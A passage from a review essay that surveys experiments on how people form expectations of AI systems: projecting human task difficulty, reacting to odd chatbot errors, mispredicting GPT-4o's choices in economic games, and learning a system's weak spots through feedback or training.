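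Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers state the conditions under which they have shown a system to be reliable. Developers would report who should use the system and for what, what equipment and data it needs, and how they measured its performance. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with the stated ones. Telling users what to compare would help them decide which cases are alike. No developer could complete the list for a chatbot, because people keep finding new uses for it, but a company can still restrict a general-purpose model to a few tasks and test it on those.

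Narrow systems largely escape the problem, and the evidence for them has improved. When Genin and Grote reviewed the field in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), researchers had run only a handful of randomised trials, and most studies of medical AI took place outside clinics. Two years later, the first results of a breast screening trial with 80,033 women provided direct evidence about the decision the AI system was meant to support. The trial randomly assigned each woman to have her scans read either by two people or by one person with the help of the system. Ratti and Zuchowski report that the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection and that staff had significantly less work in the group with AI.

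Even so, a validated system can leave a doctor with too little to tell her patient. Holm discusses an imaginary system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can say that the system is usually right, but not why it ranked this operation above a less drastic treatment. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but argues that it is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, because the patient needs reasons she can weigh against what matters to her.

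The doctor also has to decide when to overrule the system, and she cannot tell from its average accuracy whether it is right about a particular patient. Testers can help by reporting error rates for smaller groups, but small groups provide little evidence. A system that makes a mistake in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent cases. For a patient with a rare combination of illnesses, there may be only a few similar cases on record.

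## Whether human expectations mislead people about AI

When no test covers a new case, people have to guess how an AI system will handle it, and many judge by how hard the task would be for a person. This works well with colleagues, whose abilities tend to be correlated. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have run several experiments on whether it also works with AI. They have good evidence that people apply human expectations to AI, but know less about how much harm this does. Most of their results come from models that developers have since replaced.

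### How one mistake changes a forecast

Suppose that agents are either able or weak. Able agents pass 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while weak agents pass 60% and 10%. Someone who thinks both kinds equally likely then watches an agent fail an easy task. Able agents fail 5% of easy tasks and weak agents fail 40%, so by Bayes' rule

P(able | easy failure) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

If the agent had failed a hard task instead, the result would be

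P(able | hard failure) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.31

Failing a hard task is weaker evidence that the agent lacks ability than failing an easy one, because able agents often fail hard tasks too. Success is more informative on a hard task. If the agent passes one, the probability that it is able rises to 86%, compared with only 61% if it passes an easy one. She should therefore give the agent a 16% chance of passing a hard task after it fails an easy one, and a 25% chance after it fails a hard one.

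Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging an agent the ability model. It assumes that one underlying ability explains all of an agent's results and that tasks have a single order of difficulty. Test designers make similar assumptions when they estimate how good a student is at mathematics. The trouble starts when people apply the human order of difficulty to an AI system that has a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

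perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who judges AI entirely by what people find hard.

Suppose that able AI systems fail 20% of tasks and weak ones fail 60%, regardless of how hard people find the tasks. A system that fails any task then has a 25% chance of being able. Someone who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI will put that chance at 11% after a failure on a task people find easy and 31% after a failure on one they find hard. She will therefore judge the system too harshly in the first case and too leniently in the second. Her reasoning is sound apart from that assumption about which tasks are easy for AI.

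### Expectations about mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren's mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, more than the average adult. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest. The share of people who failed a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

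The researchers then asked 222 people to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person and 911 others to predict ChatGPT's. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right. More accurate estimates earned more money. Neither group knew about the other, so nothing prompted participants to compare people with AI.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was very close to the truth. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when it actually got about 80% right at every level of difficulty. A user deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for a particular task needs to know how often it fails on that kind of task, not just how often it fails overall.

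Dreyfuss and Raux found that for every ten-percentage-point rise in human difficulty, participants' expectations of ChatGPT fell by about 3 points, compared with almost 7 for a person. At least part of this gap seems to come from a belief that machines are better than people at mathematics in general, because among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, expectations of a person fell by only 3.5 points, much the same as for ChatGPT. The gap therefore may not mean that people project only about half of human difficulty onto AI.

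In another part of the experiment, participants predicted the result of one hard problem, saw how the agent had done on a different problem, and predicted again. As the ability model implies, a success raised their expectations of ChatGPT more if people found the problem hard, and a failure lowered them more if people found it easy. Difficulty had a smaller effect after failures. Based on the researchers' estimates, a failure on one of the easiest problems lowered expectations of ChatGPT by only about five percentage points more than a failure on one of the hardest.

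Newer models are much better at school mathematics than GPT-3.5. Once a model gets nearly every problem right, people are unlikely to be misled by how hard those problems are for humans. They can still be misled on other tasks, as the car-wash question and the coding agents' uneven results in unfamiliar languages showed in 2026. The experiment's lasting result is that people used human difficulty to predict a system's performance even though the two were unrelated.

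### All or nothing

Someone who believes that a single ability determines performance on all tasks will expect an AI system that beats people at hard tasks to beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux worked out how this belief would affect a firm that can use AI for hard tasks, easy tasks, or both. Suppose the firm uses AI only for the hard tasks. If the AI does better than the staff, the firm concludes that it is more able overall and gives it the easy tasks as well. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. A firm that fully projects human difficulty onto AI therefore never settles on using it for only one kind of task, even where that would be best. A firm that never tries AI because it has a low opinion of it gets no evidence that could correct that opinion.

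To test this, the researchers gave participants 60 problems, half easy for people and half hard. For each problem, the participant chose a person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether the one they chose had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best decision was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

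Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them, and active-voice descriptions of what it did. Others met the same AI as a "black box", with no name, no reference to a human being and descriptions in the passive voice. In the Morgan group, 34% gave both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best decision was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

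These figures come from a sample of only 117 people, 59 of whom met Morgan. In an earlier and larger sample, with groups of 150 and 159 people, the black-box group also gave everything to the AI less often, but they were no more likely to make the best decision. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people found hard. For the second sample, they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school", and the black-box group made better decisions. Misjudged difficulty is a reasonable explanation for the first result, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing that result, so the finding about better decisions needs to be repeated with a larger sample.

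The mistake also lost fairly few correct answers. Over the final 20 problems, the best decision would produce 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving every problem to the AI and 10.1 from giving every problem to people. Refusing to use AI would therefore have lost more than three times as many correct answers as over-using it. The researchers had chosen success rates that made over-use likely, and with other rates over-use could lose more correct answers than refusing AI.

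Participants had 60 chances to notice that the AI did equally well on both kinds of problem, and many still missed it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also expect AI to share their sense of which texts are alike. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares each question with a stock of prepared questions and gives the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so the advice is good. But Dewey sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless to the parent, but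 a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless. They also estimated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in that way, and these estimates varied widely between answers. Then 905 current or expectant parents each read three conversations that went well and two that went badly. Of these parents, 451 saw failures that were reasonable by human standards, and the other 454 saw failures that were not.

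Both kinds of failure lowered people's confidence in Dewey, but the unreasonable ones lowered their estimates of its accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. When the researchers offered a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. The link choices are stronger evidence than the later use, because only about 21 people used Dewey in those weeks.

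Dreyfuss and Raux consider this reaction a mistake, because Dewey is accurate overall and measures similarity differently from a person. A parent who had read only five conversations could not have known that. Still, she notices an absurd answer at once. If she is in a hurry, she might accept advice on where to install a car seat as an answer, but not advice on baby food. So she may lose the most trust over the mistakes that are least likely to harm her.

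### What people think an AI would choose

Many of the decisions that people now hand to AI agents have no single correct answer because they depend on what the user wants. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can predict an AI system's choices in such cases. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions involving small amounts of money, such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. Then they predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, for a busy user. They saw the exact instructions given to the chatbot, GPT-4o, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice.

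He and colleagues wanted to know whether the predictions were closer to what the AI chose or to what people chose. They scored each problem as

score = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

where P is people's average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice and X is people's own average choice. A score of 1 means that the prediction matched the AI, and 0 means that it matched people. When they could divide 100 tokens with a stranger, participants gave away 27.27 on average. They predicted that the AI would give 31.68, but it gave 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.41 from their own, so

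score = 1 − 17.26 / (17.26 + 4.41) ≈ 0.20

This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08. The measure is also a little generous because it ignores direction. In one gamble, participants bet an average of 32 of their 100 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would bet 36, but it bet 12. Their own bet would have been a more accurate prediction, yet they scored 0.15.

GPT-4o's choices did not match a familiar human character either. It gave a stranger nearly half its tokens, which looks generous. But it cooperated only 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better together if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. Participants cooperated 57% of the time and predicted that the AI would do so 51% of the time. Someone who had seen GPT-4o share its tokens, and reasoned about it as she would about a generous person, would have expected far more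 cooperation than it showed.

People also projected their own tastes. For every ten tokens above the average that a participant gave the stranger, she predicted the AI would give about 3.5 more. To check whether participants were just repeating numbers they remembered, He and colleagues asked them to predict the AI's choice in a giving problem they had not faced themselves. Those who had been generous in the other giving problems still predicted a more generous AI. Participants' bets on the gambles were much less closely related to this prediction, which suggests they were projecting their generosity in particular.

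People who used generative AI at least two days a week predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than others did, and the same was true of people who paid for an AI product. He and colleagues also found no evidence that people's tendency to project their own tastes varied much with experience. This may be because ordinary use gives people little chance to correct their predictions. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and emails seldom predicts how it would divide money and then finds out whether she was right.

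In September 2025, the researchers asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of an AI's. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, and slightly more strongly in most problems, but their predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give a stranger 23.93 of 100 tokens, and the real average was 20.13. The two groups differed somewhat in age and background, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that projection works fairly well for predicting other people. Each participant's guess leans towards her own choice, which is part of the human average she is trying to predict but has no comparable connection to GPT-4o's average choice.

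He and colleagues also show, in theory, how projection could lead people to delegate too much, and how a better AI could leave them worse off. Suppose a sensible default choice has an expected loss of 1, and the effort of studying the problem properly would be a greater loss. If the AI's choices differ from the ideal by an amount b, delegating leads to a loss of b². A user who allows for only a fifth of this difference, roughly what a score of 0.20 implies, expects a loss of (0.2b)². With b = 6 she expects to lose 1.44 by delegating, so she keeps the default and loses 1. The developer then improves the AI until b = 4. She now expects to lose 0.64, so she delegates and actually loses 16. A user with accurate beliefs would have refused both versions. The experiment did not let participants delegate, so we don't know how often this happens in practice.

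The results also depend on the model. When the researchers compared the same predictions with the choices of GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, the predictions were still wrong in most problems, but in a few they were closer to the AI's choice than to people's own. All four models are now old, and the researchers made GPT-4o answer without reasoning first. The researchers accept that future models may choose more as people expect, but they think people will go on projecting their own tastes onto AI for longer. If one user expects a generous answer and another a selfish one, and the AI gives both the same answer, at least one of them must be wrong. An assistant that adapts to each user's tastes would reduce this problem, but only for tastes it has had a chance to learn.

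### Why a stronger model can do worse

A chatbot's usefulness depends partly on which questions people give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write this as

performance in use = Σ (share of use that goes to a question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

An ordinary benchmark fixes in advance what share of the test each question makes up. In real use, what people ask depends on what they have seen the model do.

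Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When she sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, she assumes it can do all of mathematics. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. Measured by the share of correct answers, she is worse off with the stronger model, even though it can do everything the weaker one can.

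The researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, covering 79 tasks from law and literature to logical puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate, as when a correct answer about a television comedy was paired with a question about arithmetic. People treat one answer as evidence about another when the questions seem related, but a language model can still get one right and the other wrong. Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a player held at the end of a football match after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question.

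Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models on how well people's beliefs matched each model's actual answers. They needed beliefs about far more pairs of questions than they could ask people about, so they estimated them with BERT, a small language model that they trained on the survey answers. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when they gave right and wrong answers equal weight. It came last, with 0.379, when they gave wrong answers 99 times as much weight, as a very cautious user might, because its successes had made the simulated users too confident about questions it got wrong.

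The argument is sound, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. In the most cautious setting, the best of the eight models scored 0.392, only 0.013 more than GPT-4. The beliefs came from BERT rather than from people choosing what to delegate. All eight models are out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which leaves less room for overconfidence. But people now give AI longer and riskier jobs, as Yue did with her inbox, so each misplaced expectation may do more harm.

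### An experiment in which easy errors did little harm

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off AI more than errors on hard ones. They had expected this difference, which should appear if people judge AI by human standards. They showed 577 people in the United States an AI tool that drew diagrams from written descriptions. Each participant watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram of seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

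Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what they think using the tool is worth. More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could well have arisen by chance (p = 0.161).

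This need not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, because participants who saw the tool fail at simple diagrams also saw it succeed at complex ones. Under the ability model, the failures lower the estimate of the tool's ability and the successes raise it. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that fails one easy task and passes one hard task has a 43% chance of being able, compared with 41% for an agent that does the reverse. Someone who fully projected human difficulty would therefore bid almost the same in both cases. In the study of Dewey, by contrast, both groups of parents saw the same successes and only the failures differed, so nothing offset the effect of a strange mistake.

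The effect may also have been too small for the experiment to detect. In the mathematics study, an easy failure lowered people's expectations by about five percentage points more than a hard failure. With a reward of 50 cents, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, but Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of about five cents. In a survey, participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones.

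An average bid also cannot show whether people bid on the right diagrams. The tool's errors followed a simple pattern that participants could learn. Someone who had seen it fail at simple diagrams might have bid less on those and more on the complex ones. Her average would have stayed the same even though she understood the tool very well.

Anthis and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which distinguishes alignment (how well a system's errors fit what people expect) from clarity (how sure people are about where the errors will occur). Errors on simple diagrams didn't match people's expectations, but they were just as easy to notice as errors on complex ones. People may not mind a system that fails in strange places if they can tell where those places are. For example, people can easily predict what a pocket calculator can do, even though it can multiply enormous numbers but can't hold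 a conversation.

Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react as the researchers had expected. In this group, people who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. It suggests that people who have heard about AI's odd weaknesses are less surprised by them. That would not conflict with the finding that frequent users were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, because people can know that AI fails in odd places without knowing which ones.

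The experiment is good evidence that a few mistakes on easy tasks do not always put people off using AI. It is weaker evidence that human expectations are harmless, because language models' errors seldom follow such a clear pattern. A user who asks a chatbot for legal advice, a recipe and a spreadsheet formula cannot order the results by difficulty to see a pattern.

### Whether AI should seem less human

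If a human-like manner encourages projection, developers could tone it down. The delegation experiment supports this, because people mistakenly delegated everything to the AI less often when it was presented as a black box than when it was presented as Morgan. But the two versions differed in their name, logo, description and the way their answers appeared, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. This matters because developers could easily change a few pronouns, but removing the conversational style would make a chatbot harder to use.

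A plain presentation also made people expect less of the AI in general, and they gave it fewer problems during the practice rounds. The difference in over-use remained after the researchers accounted for participants' initial expectations, so lower expectations were not the whole explanation. That caution helped in an experiment where the danger was over-use, but it would make people worse off with an AI system that is better than they are at everything they might ask of it.

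People expected an AI to choose much as they would even when He and colleagues described it only as an AI chatbot and showed them its instructions. China has had rules on human-like AI in force since July 2026. A notice that a service is a machine would not be enough to prevent the errors in these experiments, because the participants already knew they were predicting an AI and needed to know how it differed from a person.

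Developers also have reasons to keep some of a system's human manner. Anthis and colleagues point out that when a system behaves like a person, users can rely on habits they already have. If the persona argument is right, human terms also help people predict what an assistant will try to do. The harm in the mathematics and delegation experiments came from a different inference, in which people judged the system's abilities by what humans find difficult. A developer might therefore keep the friendly tone but state plainly which tasks look easy but often defeat the system. None of these experiments tested that combination, but it would fit what Anthis and colleagues say about clarity, because users would not have to discover those tasks through repeated failures.

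### What would settle the question

Researchers would first have to measure how well a task's difficulty for humans predicts current models' performance on the work people actually give them. Dreyfuss and Raux did this for school mathematics by giving the same problems to people and ChatGPT. A similar study of email, spreadsheets, legal questions and code would show where human expectations are a good guide. It should compare people's forecasts with simply predicting the system's average success rate for every task. In the mathematics study, someone who had answered "82%" every time would have avoided wrongly predicting a decline from easy to hard problems.

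Participants should then choose which tasks to delegate and bear the consequences of mistakes, because a wrong forecast matters only if it changes what someone does. The researchers would need to report choices task by task, since mistakes can cancel out in an average. They should include decisions about preferences as well as tasks with correct answers, because an AI system could become almost perfect at mathematics and still spend a user's money in ways she would not.

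Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easy the pattern of errors is to notice. Some participants would see errors on simple diagrams and others on complex ones, as before. For others, the errors would occur at random or depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in the labels. Some participants would also receive a description of the pattern. The researchers expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than a strange one.

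Adding a human-like and a plain version of the same system to this design would show whether presentation matters once people know where the system makes errors. If Morgan's users did as well as the black box's users after reading a short description of the system's weak spots, developers could keep Morgan's name and manner and publish the description. If they kept giving Morgan tasks it fails, the manner itself would be causing harm, and developers would have a reason to change it even if users liked it.

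## Whether people can learn to predict AI, and whether the learning lasts

Publishing a list of a system's weak spots helps only if people can learn from it and the system stays as described. Frequent use alone doesn't seem to teach people much about predicting AI, since the regular AI users in He and colleagues' study predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than other participants. Results have been better in experiments where researchers told people after each guess what the system had done, although the researchers mostly tested people on the system they had just studied.

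### Fifty examples of one system

Chandrasekaran and colleagues first measured what people expected of Vicki, the program that answered questions about pictures, when they knew only that it was an AI trained for that job. On a standard test, Vicki got 62.2% of questions right, compared with 83.3% for people. Eighty-eight people looked at pictures and questions and guessed whether Vicki would answer correctly. They guessed "yes" about 75% of the time, often even for counting questions. Their guesses were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always said "yes". When the researchers weighted Vicki's successes and failures equally, people scored 54%, compared with 50% for always saying "yes", so they had only a slight idea of where Vicki would fail.

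The training experiment used seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?" Each participant got one of these questions with 100 different pictures, 50 for training and then 50 for the test. During training, some participants learned after every guess what Vicki had done. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier pictures. Others went through the same number of pictures without feedback.

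One group guessed whether Vicki would answer correctly, and another guessed its exact answer. The researchers picked the second group's pictures at random, so the question often did not fit the picture.

| Average accuracy in the test | Whether Vicki would be right | Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same guess for a question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
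| People with feedback on 50 examples | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The top row shows the score from always guessing that Vicki would be right, or from always giving its most common answer to the question. People without feedback scored lower than this when predicting exact answers because they did not know which of the 1,000 possible answers Vicki gave most often. Those with feedback did much better, so they had learned more than its most common answers. For example, they noticed that Vicki usually answered "What time is it?" with a period such as "daytime" instead of a clock time, and that the numbers it gave depended on the rough layout of the scene.

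The researchers also tried teaching exact answers by showing groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer. Participants shown groups did much better during training, guessing 68.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single pictures. But in the test, which used single pictures for everyone, they got only 41.6% right, compared with 51.1% for those who had trained on single pictures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that looking for what a group had in common kept people from noticing what mattered in each picture. Teachers of AI literacy could easily make the same mistake by grouping similar failures to make a lesson clear, because users meet failures one at a time and mixed with other cases.

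Some participants got feedback and saw one of three displays of Vicki's internal workings. The first was a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. The second highlighted the parts of the picture and the words of the question that Vicki weighted most. The third highlighted parts of the picture using a different method, Grad-CAM. None of the displays produced a statistically significant improvement over feedback alone, and in some cases people did worse. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the displays.

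The displays may have left out the most useful information. A small neural network that received Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers correctly predicted Vicki's successes and failures 81% of the time, while a cut-off based on Vicki's confidence in the top answer was right 60% of the time. But the network had trained on tens of thousands of examples, and a person could hardly find the same patterns in 50 examples.

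Each of these averages comes from at most 14 participants, or only seven if the main comparison had 28 in total, as the paper states. Even with so few people, a gain of 30 percentage points on exact answers is hard to attribute to chance, but a modest benefit from the displays could easily have gone undetected.

Learning about Vicki was also about as easy as learning about an AI system can be. Participants were tested only on the one question they had studied, so they never had to decide which lesson applied. Vicki always gave the same answer to the same question and picture, whereas a chatbot may respond differently to the same prompt. Vicki also made plenty of mistakes to learn from, since an accuracy of 62.2% means about 19 wrong answers to 50 typical questions. A system that is wrong 2% of the time makes one mistake in 50 answers on average, which is too few to show a pattern. As models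 improve, users therefore need either many more examples or someone to collect the failures for them.

### Learning from scores

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that feedback only partly corrected people's expectations. In the experiment, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose language models that did about as well in each topic as the people they stood in for.

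Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

They also learned something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A statistical model that allowed for a separate ability in each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single overall ability. But they expected the AI's scores in different topics to be much more closely related than a person's, although the real scores were about equally related for AI and people. After one set on each topic, participants who had seen a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video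 games, where their first guesses had already been too low. Even in the last round, their estimates for each topic were too close to the AI's overall average.

The results probably differ from those of the Vicki experiment largely because participants got a different kind of feedback. People who studied Vicki saw it respond to the same question 50 times. In the trivia experiment, participants saw the AI's total score four times for each topic, and the topic changed after every set. Four scores are limited evidence of someone's knowledge of art history, so participants had reason not to rely on them too heavily. But participants who got the same kind of feedback about a person distinguished better between topics. Those who got feedback about the AI seem to have learned more slowly because they believed that AI has one general level of ability.

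Participants used themselves as a guide to other people more than to the AI. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimates for the AI changed much less. This seems at odds with He and colleagues' finding that generous people predicted a more generous AI. Perhaps people use themselves as a guide to what an AI would choose but not to how much it knows.

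The participants were crowd workers doing a single task, and the models were much weaker than today's. Current models would probably answer most of these questions correctly, so people would have fewer differences between topics to learn. In harder work, accuracy still differs between topics, and a higher average score gives people no reason to stop believing that a model has a single general ability.

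### Training people to rely on the right answers

Predicting a system better is useful only if it changes when people accept the system's answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people directly when to accept an answer. They assumed that people apply what they learn from an example to similar cases, so they chose a small set of examples that would cover as many cases as possible. Crowd workers then answered questions that required combining several facts. They worked through the examples with an AI system's help and tried to write guidelines for when to defer to it.

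Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards. The lessons may not explain the difference, because the researchers could not choose who would draw them. Workers who were more careful or better at the task may have both written better guidelines and answered more questions correctly. The result also implies that some people can study good examples and still learn the wrong rule.

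In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore gave people the rules. Their program looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group by comparing its cases with similar cases outside it. Users learned the descriptions in a short training session before they started work.

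The training improved people's accuracy by about 5% when they looked for traffic lights in blurred road scenes. It was less effective when people answered multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, possibly because ChatGPT's explanations already gave them some idea of when to trust it. Some participants received no training, only advice during the task on whether to use the AI's answer. They did worse and took longer than people who had neither training nor advice. Telling users when to trust a system is therefore not a safe substitute for teaching them how it behaves. The gain from training was modest, though, and for many tasks it would have to be weighed against the time the training takes.

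The order of the examples can matter too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* cites an experiment in which people predicted a system's performance more accurately if their first impression of it was positive. This could be a problem for a course on AI's failures that starts with the worst ones to get students' attention.

### Whether people who understand people do better

If skill with people carries over to AI, some users may need less training than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people answer reasoning questions, some alone and some with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model from Meta.

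According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone got about 56% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and working with Llama improved it by 23, a difference of only 6 points, even though the models' own scores were 32 points apart. Llama was wrong more often than the people it was helping, so they presumably ignored many of its answers and used the good ones.

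Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and, separately, with AI. People who were better at inferring other people's perspectives and adapting to them did better with AI, but not alone. The researchers also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied from moment to moment with how well the person took the AI's perspective.

The prompts suggest how this might work. Some participants asked the chatbot to help them "answer this question" without telling it what the question was. Others told it they were bad at mathematics and wanted an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old. Riedl told Northeastern University that he thinks a better theory of mind leads people to write better prompts, which improve the AI's answers and then the person's.

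The evidence fits this chain but doesn't establish it. People with a good theory of mind did no better when working alone, which suggests that their advantage with AI wasn't due to higher general intelligence. Lasting differences between people, such as education, cannot easily explain changes from one moment to the next, but effort could. Someone who finds a question interesting may write a fuller prompt and also check the answer more carefully. To separate these causes, researchers could teach perspective-taking to a random half of the participants and see whether that half did better with AI.

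Even if Riedl is right about the cause, the skill he describes may have little to do with predicting AI. Someone who includes the question in her prompt knows that the chatbot can't see her screen, which is a small part of a theory of AI mind. When she says she is bad at mathematics, she is helping the chatbot understand her. She can do both without knowing what kinds of mistakes it makes, and the study measured how well people solved problems, not how well they predicted the chatbot. Its result gives some support to the view that human social skills are a good starting point with AI, but those skills are probably not enough to predict choices as inconsistent by human standards as GPT-4o's.

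### Teaching grandmasters to play like AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught grandmasters unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker sequences it had considered. They then looked for a simple direction along which the preferred sequence scored higher at every step. This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already known.

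To narrow these down, they first tested whether examples of a concept could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it to choose the final version's moves in new positions. Only 2.4% of the candidates passed. They then kept the concepts that were easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, provoking a pawn advance, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed, and a few moves later AlphaZero could profitably give up its queen. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces.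 The new idea was to combine them in a position where the usual principles suggest something simpler.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. They tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. All four improved. One went from solving none of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, while the strongest at the start went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

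Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and its main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Each grandmaster saw only four puzzles per concept in each phase, and some puzzles were probably harder than others. After seeing several strange moves by AlphaZero, the grandmasters may also have started to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think players of this standard are less likely to do this, because they always look for unusual ideas, but they cannot rule it out.

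An earlier version of AlphaZero learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters' training had no such comparison, which would have required giving half of them random positions to study. The study therefore shows that experts can learn to choose more of AlphaZero's moves, but it is much less clear that they learned the particular concepts.

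These grandmasters also had two advantages that most AI users lack. They knew enough chess to work out why a move was good without an explanation, and they could safely treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer. Someone who studies a chatbot's legal advice has to consider whether an unfamiliar argument is a new idea or a mistake.

### When developers replace the system

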